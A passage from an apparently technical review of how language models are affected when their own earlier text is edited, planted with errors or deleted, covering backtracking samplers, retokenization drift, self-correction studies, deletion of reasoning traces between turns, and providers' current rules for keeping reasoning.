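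| Method | Where it resumes after an error | Average quality (1 to 5) | Model runs per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Does not go back | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Masking | Just before the forbidden token | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| AprAD | Usually at a recent token with several likely alternatives | 4.52 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | At the beginning | 1.72 | 321 |

Masking often left the model partway through a word it could no longer spell, so it wrote "unches" for "inches". ASAp scored low because the researchers stopped every attempt after 2,000 model runs, and by then it had often produced only a word or two.

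Going back further takes much less computation when errors are rarer. In a second test, the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 wrote programs while a detector looked for names that didn't exist. On the 233 tasks where the methods led to different programs, 22.1% of programs passed their tests with masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed 1.08 model runs per token and ASAp 1.56. Over the whole benchmark, the advantage over masking was only about one percentage point.

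### Removing overused phrases

Sometimes the developer wants to change the model's distribution. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a sampler that removes phrases language models overuse in fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Banning the first token of each phrase would also block harmless words. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, a ban on "cat" affects every word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, cuts back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is:

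P_new = P_old · 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which allows the phrase freely, to 1, which in effect forbids it. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best token, "Mural", 0.0005. Setting s to 0.2 lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still too unlikely relative to "Tapestry" to pass the sampler's filter, so the model writes "Tapestry" again and the sampler keeps it.

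This is local rejection, because everything before the phrase stays. Sentences that lead up to a cliché remain as common as before, but they end differently. In tests on Gemma-3-12B with lists of up to 8,000 patterns, the sampler removed every listed pattern and scored above the unmodified model on a writing rubric. Banning the first token of each pattern instead reduced the score from about 68 out of 100 to 28 with the longest list. However, GPT-5 did the grading, and Paech and colleagues call for a repeat with human raters.

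The sampler also slows generation, cutting throughput by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst-case figures, since few users would need such long lists. Part of the slowdown comes from their implementation, which generates text in chunks and checks for banned patterns only after each chunk. To avoid the delay, they fine-tuned the model on choices recorded by the sampler. This removed 83 to 92% of the patterns with little change in quality. Other developers train a model to emit a backspace or reset token, so that it starts the deletion itself.

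### When an edit cuts through a token

All of these methods delete whole tokens, but a user who shortens an answer in a text box edits characters. The service receives the edited string and has to split it into tokens again, often with several possible results. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by Microsoft Research's Agent Lightning team on the website of the serving program vLLM, gives the example of "HAVING". A model may generate the word as H + AVING, and a tokenizer may later split it into HAV + ING. The text looks the same, but the model receives different tokens. This can also limit cache reuse. SGLang looks up stored entries by their token sequence, so it can reuse them only up to the first token that differs.

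A shortened text can end partway through what would normally be a single token, which can affect how the model continues it. Some tokenizers have a single token for "://", so the training data rarely contains ":" followed by a separate "//". If an edited text ends in "http:", the model may not continue it as a web address. Token healing fixes this by removing the ":" token and then allowing only tokens that begin with a colon, so the model can generate "://". Removing one token isn't always enough. If an edit leaves "HAVI", split as HAV + I, healing can lead to HAV + ING but not to H + AVING, because it keeps HAV.

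Models can often handle input text that has been split into tokens in unusual ways. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on 20 benchmarks. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance with randomly chosen splits, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Base models, which haven't had that training, treated the odd splits as misspellings, imitated them and drifted into nonsense. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks. Both papers changed the tokenization of input text, so they don't directly measure what happens when a model's own output is fed back to it as different tokens.

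In reinforcement learning, even a harmless-looking change of tokens can matter. An agent attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. If the software stored the attempts only as text, the text must be tokenized again, and training may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. The Agent Lightning team calls this retokenization drift and gives two other causes. Software may convert a tool call into a data object and back, which can change its spacing or repair a formatting error, so that training never penalizes the error. The generation and training programs may also mark conversation turns differently.

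The altered tokens are off-policy text, and the team suggests that they make training unstable, although the post gives no measurements. A common correction reweights each token by comparing its probability under the model being trained with that under the model that generated it. This doesn't work here because the two token sequences don't line up. The team worked with vLLM's developers to add an option, available from version 0.10.2, that returns the original token IDs along with the text. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Compatible HTTP Server On Policy Correction* documents the same problem when text from one model call becomes part of the next. LMSYS (2026) recommends a rule called "token-in-token-out", which requires training to use the exact token sequence that the model read and wrote. Software that edits an agent's history as text can follow this rule only if it keeps the original token IDs for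 everything it leaves unchanged.

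## Errors in the model's own text, planted, left or removed

A sampler that backtracks to an error also removes everything written after it. In practice, an error often stays in the context because nobody has noticed it, or software removes the error but keeps the later text. Several groups have studied these cases by editing a model's text, or supplying it themselves, and then running the model on the full edited text, so that text mismatch is the only effect involved.

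### Setting the share of errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a simple task lasting many turns. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

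A small, constant error rate would produce some decline of this kind. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, the probability that it completes H turns without a mistake is p^H. At p = 0.99, this probability falls to one half after 69 turns. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant rate can't explain. The cause could be the growing length of the context or the errors in it.

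To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Histories with different shares of errors are the same length, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the errors.

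Both causes mattered. Larger models coped better with length, and three very large ones (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, and greater size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and compare it to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. Their comparison is close to the argument about careful and careless authors.

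The Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect when thinking was switched on, which made them write a reasoning trace before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks rather than to continue a text in the most likely way. Another is that the software removed earlier reasoning traces from the history, so the model reasoned from scratch on each turn. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, but in that test the earlier reasoning, which a program had written, stayed in the history.

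How quickly a model fails also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to rise by one at each step remained reliable where the running total had failed, but inserting blocks of other text harmed the counter far more than it harmed the work within a single step.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are much weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the researchers classified the failures by hand and had no matching runs without the earlier errors.

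### Bad reasoning planted in a trace

The planted errors in the running-total task were single numbers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted whole passages of bad reasoning. Their main subjects were the R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which learned from the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Each question had up to four bad passages to go with it:

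- an uninformative one, made of filler such as "Let me break this down step by step";
- an irrelevant one, which solves an unrelated question;
- a misdirecting one, which solves a slightly altered version of the question;
- an incorrect one, in which a weaker model works on the right question and gets it wrong.

The researchers first tested whether a model could identify a bad passage. They showed it the question and the passage and asked, for example, whether the passage had solved a different question. Larger models did better, and the largest were nearly perfect on irrelevant passages. All of them did badly on incorrect passages. The models were much better at solving the questions from scratch than at judging whether an existing solution was right.

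The second test placed the same passages at the start of the model's own reasoning trace and left the trace open so that the model could change course. Without these passages, every model's average accuracy was above 0.7. All four kinds of passage reduced accuracy, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant passages, which the models had easily identified, were among the most harmful. A model that can recognize a bad passage when asked may therefore still follow it when it appears in its own trace.

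Full-length passages are a severe test because they reach a final answer and leave the model little to do. Yang and colleagues also tried passages cut to their first 10%. With short irrelevant passages, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. The pattern weakened with longer passages and disappeared at full length, where models of all sizes did badly.

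The researchers read 30 successful and 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the question only when it wrote its final response, and in 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the irrelevant topic. It rechecked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but only the steps of the irrelevant problem, not the question itself.

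Adding an instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy with either kind of passage.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models with distractions in each model's own style. They let a model begin a problem, stopped it partway, and inserted the first fifth of its reasoning about another problem. The model then continued to an answer. For the main comparison they used only problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, so any failure was due to the insertion. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the mathematics problems and 59.1% of the programming problems. The results for some of the models in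 mathematics were:

| Model | Average benchmark score | Problems still solved after the distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The three Qwen3 models in the table fit the finding that larger models recover less well, although a fourth Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, recovered 87.8% of the time. The four models with about 32 billion parameters recovered between 29% and 80% of the time, so training must also matter a great deal. Li and Goyal tested this by training small models on only correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than the others, even though their benchmark scores were similar.

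A distraction did the most harm at the start of the trace. Reasoning models usually begin by restating the question. When Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph and inserted the distraction after it, recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. The restatement added no information, since the question was still in the prompt. Redundant text that software might delete to save space can therefore help a model recover from a distraction.

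Correct reasoning from a stronger model helped little on hard problems. Li and Goyal chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its trace with between 20% and 80% of the stronger model's correct reasoning. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten models tested. On each model's own set of hard problems, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and gave a wrong one. The low scores may reflect the difficulty of the problems as much as the unfamiliar text.

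In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's step-by-step reasoning short or planted mistakes in it to test whether the final answer depended on the written steps. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, points out that this measures whether the conclusion is consistent with the steps, not whether the model can correct a mistake. A model that follows a planted mistake to a wrong answer does well on consistency but badly on correction. On Tsui's measure of correction, newer models that write long reasoning traces do much better than ordinary ones.

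### The same error in the user's message and in the model's answer

Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In a simple example, the words "The answer is 3" follow a question asking what 1 + 1 is. When those words are in the user's message, the model replies that the answer is 2. When they are inserted into the model's own turn, the model ends the turn without correcting them. The model's reply to the user shows that it can correct the error, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to do so in its own turn.

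The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of correct answers falls when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. If the rate falls from 80% to 20%, the blind spot is 75%. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was 83% even on the trivial questions. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. There is little evidence of this kind about commercial models because few services let customers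 insert text into the model's turn.

The two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. The model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but after an error in its own turn it continues an answer that may already look complete. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. Tsui also measured how the internal vectors of two small models differed between the conditions. Shifting these vectors towards their values after a user's error made the models correct more errors in their own turns.

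Adding the word "Wait" after the error also reduced the blind spot, by 89.3% on average. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer only 4.5% of the time after an error in its own turn, but 79.3% of the time with "Wait" added. With thinking on, it reached the right answer 89.4% of the time without the added word. Reasoning models in general had a small blind spot or none. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In several common collections of example answers, the median number of words or phrases that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", is zero per answer. In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170.

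"Wait" seems to work much better in Tsui's tests than a similar phrase did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Yang's models already wrote reasoning traces, and they had to correct a whole passage of bad reasoning, often with a conclusion, rather than the shorter answer that Tsui's models mostly faced.

The 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Many natural errors survive because the model can't recognize them, whether they appear in its own text or a user's. Planted errors are easier to spot because they are often ones the model would have been unlikely to make.

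If role matters, moving text to a different role may help when it can't be deleted. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the work arrives as outside input. The paper suggests that this avoids the blind spot but doesn't measure whether it does.

### Leaving out the model's earlier replies

Software can also remove all the model's messages from a conversation and keep only the user's. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tried this on real chatbot conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. They compared the full history with several reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged which of two responses was better.

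Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than the full history. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Replacing every reply with a placeholder reduced quality modestly, and deleting the entire history, including the user's messages, reduced it substantially. These results are less surprising given that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. In the main test, the replies came from the recorded conversations, so the models were mostly reading another model's text. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies, omitting them often worked about as well as keeping them.

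Old replies are harmful when the model carries over something that no longer applies. In one conversation, the user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, then later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With the old reply in the context, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. An automated judge found this kind of carryover in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2. For the cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length. The carryover disappeared in every case, so length wasn't the cause. But the model could hardly copy text that had been removed, and the test didn't count any new errors caused by removing it.

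Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did count both. They used a benchmark that splits a task's instructions across several messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, five models scored between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) lower than when they received all the instructions at once. The researchers then replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

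Removing the model's replies from 2,973 conversations raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of only about a seventh of the average loss. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the success rate rose from 69% to 75%, as 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The average score rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved.

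Shorter context didn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared once. The content of the old replies must have made the difference, although repeated acknowledgements are also unusual text for a model to continue from.

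### When removing an error is enough

Deletion works best when the remaining text still contains everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues improved Gemma3-12B's results on the running-total task by keeping only the most recent turns, which worked because the latest total already includes all the earlier numbers. They note that such a fixed window suits only tasks that don't depend on older text. In the benchmark used by Li and colleagues, all the requirements come from the user, so the model can often solve the task from the user's messages alone.

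Deletion fails when a later message refers to something in the deleted reply. In one conversation described by Huang and colleagues, the user asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the context doesn't show which reference the user means.

An error can also affect later text after it is deleted. Suppose the numbers in the running-total task are 20, 15 and 10, and the model replies 20, 36 and 46. The second total should be 35. If software deletes the "36", no visible mistake remains, since 46 is a possible total, but every later total will still be one too high. Deleting the error might make new mistakes less likely, which is what accuracy at turn 100 measures, but it wouldn't correct the sum. To do that, the software would also have to replace the 46, or delete everything from the first wrong total onward and generate it again.

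Li and colleagues came closest to this second remedy in an experiment they call Turn Surgery. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with complete instructions, replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate all its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 10.8% did harm and 57.6% changed nothing. The effect hardly depended on how recent the reply was, so choosing replies by age, such as deleting the oldest, wouldn't target the harmful ones.

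These figures probably overstate the benefit. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the researchers chose only failures, so a replacement could help but couldn't make the result worse. Testing several replies in each conversation also made a chance success more likely. The researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects two more times, and 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

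Turn Surgery also avoids the hardest case, because the model rewrites every reply that might have depended on the missing reply. In the earlier addition example, deleting only line 3 removed a single wrong step but kept the steps the model had derived from it. None of the experiments described here does this to a reasoning trace.

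## Deleting past reasoning between turns

Most deletions of a model's own text are routine and unrelated to errors. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before each answer or tool call, and much of the software that runs such models deletes that trace once the user sends the next message. It keeps the answers, tool calls and tool results. Traces are often longer than answers, so by the second turn a model may have lost most of what it wrote.

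### How the traces disappear

A chat template, a short program that developers publish with a model, converts a conversation's list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model processes. It adds markers that show whose turn it is and controls which parts of each message are included. A template can therefore delete earlier reasoning traces from the model's input in every conversation without the user seeing any change.

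A company that offers its model over the internet can do the same on its own servers. Anthropic's *Thinking* gives an example for the company's older Claude models. A user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model writes a trace, calls a weather tool, reads the result, writes a second trace and answers. Both traces stay in the context during this work. When the user sends another message, the service removes the traces but keeps the question, the tool call, the result and the answer. A turn here lasts from one user message to the next, however many tools the model calls in between.

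Client programs also drop reasoning traces by accident. MiniMax (2025), whose M2 model reasons between tool calls, found that its users' programs did this. It blamed the widely used Chat Completions interface, which had no way to send reasoning back with the next request. Many applications left the reasoning out even when their interface supported sending it.

Conversations also lose their reasoning traces when they move from one company's model to another's. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes routing services that forward requests this way. Most providers encrypt their traces, and the services usually strip them all before forwarding.

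Deleting past reasoning between turns is probably the most common way deployed models lose their own tokens, because it happens by default at every new turn. Li and colleagues cite a count of 94,000 conversations in which 73% of user interactions ran over several turns. The deletion normally causes only a text mismatch, because the service recomputes the cached states after the first missing reasoning trace. The model then continues from a record of its actions that omits most of its reasons for them.

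### Eight models with and without their earlier traces

Li and colleagues measured the cost on eight open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used the multi-turn tasks of BFCL v4, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model carries out a user's requests by calling tools over two to eight turns. The benchmark's own checker graded each session on the final state, the order of the calls and the turns where the model should have made no call. It had no information about which traces the model had seen. Each model worked under three conditions:

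- the software kept every trace;
- it deleted the traces of all earlier turns;
- it deleted the traces of the first 40% of turns, rounded down, and kept the later ones (mid-session deletion).

Actions, tool results and the current turn's reasoning trace stayed in the context throughout. Five models each ran 794 tasks and three each ran 200, all with three random seeds per condition. The last column of the table gives the share of sessions in which the model made the same call at least twice, with conditions in the same order.

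| Model | Success, all traces kept | Success, earlier traces deleted | Success, first 40% deleted | Sessions with repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | 18.5 / 26.5 / 22.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 15.0 / 7.8 / 11.2% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 30.3 / 30.2 / 29.7% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 38.5 / 34.7 / 36.8% |
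| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | 44.4 / 46.1 / 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 37.1 / 36.4 / 36.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | 34.3 / 35.7 / 34.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 16.8 / 22.7 / 66.4% |

Baichuan-M2-32B completed 309 of 596 sessions (51.8%) with its earlier reasoning traces and 3 of 573 (0.5%) when they were deleted. That is a drop of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 47.2 to 55.3), and the drop was similar for all three seeds. Deleting the traces lowered GLM-Z1-9B's completion rate by 16.5 points and changed the rates of five other models by at most 3.1 points in either direction. R1-Distill-14B's rate rose by 3.9 points, but it still failed more than 95% of the time.

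Model size doesn't predict the result. Among the three models with 32 billion parameters, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2. The loss also varies with the kind of task. Baichuan-M2-32B lost 64.7 points on the basic tasks but only 7.8 on tasks where a function it needed was missing.

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of deletion for one model, Qwen3-32B, on 200 tasks. They deleted 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the earlier traces, and in a sixth run they deleted a different, randomly chosen half. The success rate was 56.5% with nothing deleted and 55.0% with everything deleted. The other four results lay between 53.0% and 56.0%, and none differed reliably from the result with nothing deleted.

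They suggest that earlier traces keep a model on course from one turn to the next, rather than store intermediate results. If the traces stored results, deleting more of them should have lowered the score more, and it didn't. But Qwen3-32B lost nothing even when all its earlier traces were deleted, so the test couldn't show whether the loss grows with the amount deleted. The same test would be more informative on Baichuan-M2-32B, which lost 37.1 points when the traces from the first 40% of turns were deleted, nearly three quarters of what it lost when all of them were.

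### Repeating work, looping and stopping

The records of tool calls show more than the success rates do. Li and colleagues distinguish three patterns in them:

- **Compensation.** Qwen3-8B solved one task in 6 calls with its traces and in 410 calls without them. On another task it needed only one extra call.
- **Looping.** Under mid-session deletion, R1-Distill-14B issued the same command to list a folder's files 418 times in one session.
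- **Quiet failure.** Baichuan-M2-32B reached the correct state in 4 calls on one task with its traces. Without them it changed folders once and then did nothing more.

Failures are hardest for an operator to spot when the model doesn't repeat itself more often. GLM-Z1-9B lost most of its success rate after the deletion but repeated itself less, so a monitor for repeated calls would have missed the problem. By contrast, R1-Distill-14B's success rate rose slightly under mid-session deletion, while the share of its sessions with repeated calls rose from 16.8% to 66.4%.

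That share was only 22.7% when all of R1-Distill-14B's earlier traces were deleted, so deleting the traces from only some turns disturbed the model far more than deleting them all. GLM-Z1-32B also did worse after partial deletion than after full deletion, but Baichuan-M2-32B and GLM-Z1-9B did better after partial deletion.

The evidence for compensation is weaker than for the other two patterns. It comes from individual sessions, and a model that samples tokens at random can make a different number of calls from run to run even when nothing is deleted. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B made more calls overall without its traces, but they don't give a total. Its rate of repeated calls rose by only 1.7 points.

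### How far the results reach

The study is a preprint about one benchmark, and its largest models have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Most of the models failed most tasks under every condition. R1-Distill-14B's gain, from 17 successes to 92 in about 1,900 sessions each, is therefore weak evidence of how a model that can complete the tasks would be affected.

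Li and colleagues excluded sessions whose failures they couldn't attribute to either the model or the infrastructure. This left R1-Distill-14B with 1,852 valid sessions out of a possible 2,382 when all traces were kept. For Baichuan-M2-32B under mid-session deletion, they list 632 valid sessions, but three runs of 200 tasks make only 600, and they don't explain the difference. These problems couldn't plausibly account for a fall from 51.8% to 0.5%, but they make effects of a few percentage points less certain.

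Small tests can mislead. In an earlier test on 40 tasks, GLM-Z1-32B scored 53.3% with traces and 43.3% without, but the gap shrank to 1.3 points in the full study. Li and colleagues recommend that operators screen each new model by running 200 tasks with its traces and 200 without. Their formula gives this screen a margin of error of about 9.6 points either way. They advise keeping the traces only if the whole interval around the measured gap lies above 10 points. If deleting traces really lowered a model's score by 15 points, the screen would therefore still classify deletion as safe about 83% of the time.

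### Whether training explains the difference

Models of the same size may react so differently to deletion in part because they tolerate it better when their training data contained it. If a developer trained a model on conversations without earlier reasoning traces, a stripped history matches its training and a complete one does not. The reverse is true if the training conversations kept every trace. Some developers go further and train a model to discard its own finished reasoning, so deletion becomes a normal part of the task.

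Li and colleagues suggest training as a likely cause but don't test it. They also don't report what the eight models' official templates do with earlier traces, which leaves some doubt about the main result because their software passed every request through those templates. If a template removes earlier traces, the model never received them even when the software "kept" them. The first two conditions would then be identical, and deletion would appear to have no effect because it happened in both.

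The flat results for Qwen3-32B and Ling-mini-2.0 are what we would expect if both conditions gave the models the same text. Two other models showed differences large enough to make that unlikely for them. Qwen3-8B repeated calls in 37.0% of sessions after mid-session deletion and in 44.4% with all traces kept, a gap of about five standard errors by a rough calculation. GLM-Z1-32B's success rate fell from 29.1% to 23.8%, or about four standard errors. The two GLM models also complicate the explanation from training. They come from the same developer, so if they share a template and similar training conversations, something else must explain why one lost 16.5 points and the other 1.3.

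*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) contradicts the finding that keeping earlier traces made little difference for Qwen3-8B. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, keeping them improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5%. According to the paper, many multi-turn training sets omit intermediate reasoning, so models trained on them would have seen mostly stripped histories. A difference in templates might explain the conflicting results, but no published test has compared the templates.

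Developers' own figures fit the explanation better, though they come from companies with a product to promote. MiniMax built M2 to reason between tool calls and to carry that reasoning forward, and reported these scores with and without it:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² (tasks with a simulated user) | 87 | 64 |
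| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

Deleting earlier reasoning lowers scores by 2.2 to 23 points. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka describes later tests by MiniMax in which removing it again lowered performance consistently. The largest effects in those tests were on deep search and software engineering, whereas software repair had shown the smallest effect in 2025. In *Aligning to What?*, MiniMax suggests that many complaints about M2 came from users who had accidentally discarded its reasoning, and says that discarding reasoning is common practice with simpler reasoning models.

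These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who always kept the reasoning from the turn in progress. MiniMax probably discarded that reasoning, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp usually consist of one request followed by a long series of tool calls.

A similar deletion within a task affected a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not its plans or its conclusions about the rules. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

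OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each change alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. The engineers observed that the model thought for less time before each move when its reasoning was kept, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game. They also state that OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official software had given GPT-5.6 Sol a history unlike those it was trained on.

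### What the providers now do

Providers have been moving towards keeping more reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, said that reasoning tokens were discarded between turns and that developers should send back only the reasoning since the last user message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* then introduced a setting that lets the model reuse reasoning from earlier turns. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Conversation state*, Google's *Thought signatures*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Anthropic's guide.

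| Provider | Reasoning from the turn in progress | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Developers should return all of it | Stays in the context if the developer selects "all_turns" |
| Anthropic, newer models | Developers must return it during tool use | Stays in the context by default |
| Anthropic, older models | Developers must return it during tool use | The service removes it |
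| Google, Gemini 3 | Developers must return it with tool calls, or the request fails | Google recommends returning it but doesn't check |
| DeepSeek | Developers must return it with tool calls, or the request fails | Same rule if the model called a tool; otherwise the service ignores it |

Anthropic's newer models keep past reasoning traces by default, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though its small Haiku models did so only from version 5.5. The company states that keeping the traces does not hurt performance, but gives no measurements. Retained traces take up space in the context, and customers pay for them as input. Developers can override the default in either direction.

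DeepSeek's rule depends on whether the model called a tool. If a user asks which of 9.11 and 9.8 is greater, the model answers without a tool, and the service ignores that turn's reasoning later even if the developer sends it. If the user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model calls one tool for the date and another for the forecast, and the developer must include that turn's reasoning in every later request. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets a similar rule for the company's MiMo models and warns that missing reasoning leaves the context incomplete. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek as advising developers to discard earlier reasoning and Anthropic as removing it. DeepSeek's current rules no longer match that description, and Anthropic's now match it only for older Claude models.

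A service that keeps reasoning traces may also limit which ones a developer can delete. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out rules for certain recent models and accounts. A developer can remove the oldest traces, but removing one from the middle makes all the later ones invalid. The service then rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen that option, drops the invalid traces and continues. This validity check also guards against tampering. Anthropic's help article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, warns that dropping traces can significantly increase the number of output tokens, possibly because the model repeats its earlier reasoning.

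Traces can still disappear when a conversation changes models, even within one company. Claude Fable 5.1 can read the traces of Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read those of Fable 5.1, so switching from Fable to Opus drops them all. Google lets developers importing a conversation from another model put a placeholder where the encrypted reasoning would be. When a switch drops the traces, the early turns have none and the later ones do, as in the mid-session condition that made R1-Distill-14B loop. The early turns are also off-policy text, because a different model wrote them. Li and colleagues had each model continue its own session, so their figures don't include any effect of off-policy turns.

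## What remains in the cache after text is deleted

A service that deletes an old reasoning trace normally recomputes the cached states for the tokens after it. If it didn't, the deleted text could still affect what the model writes.

### Two routes to the next token

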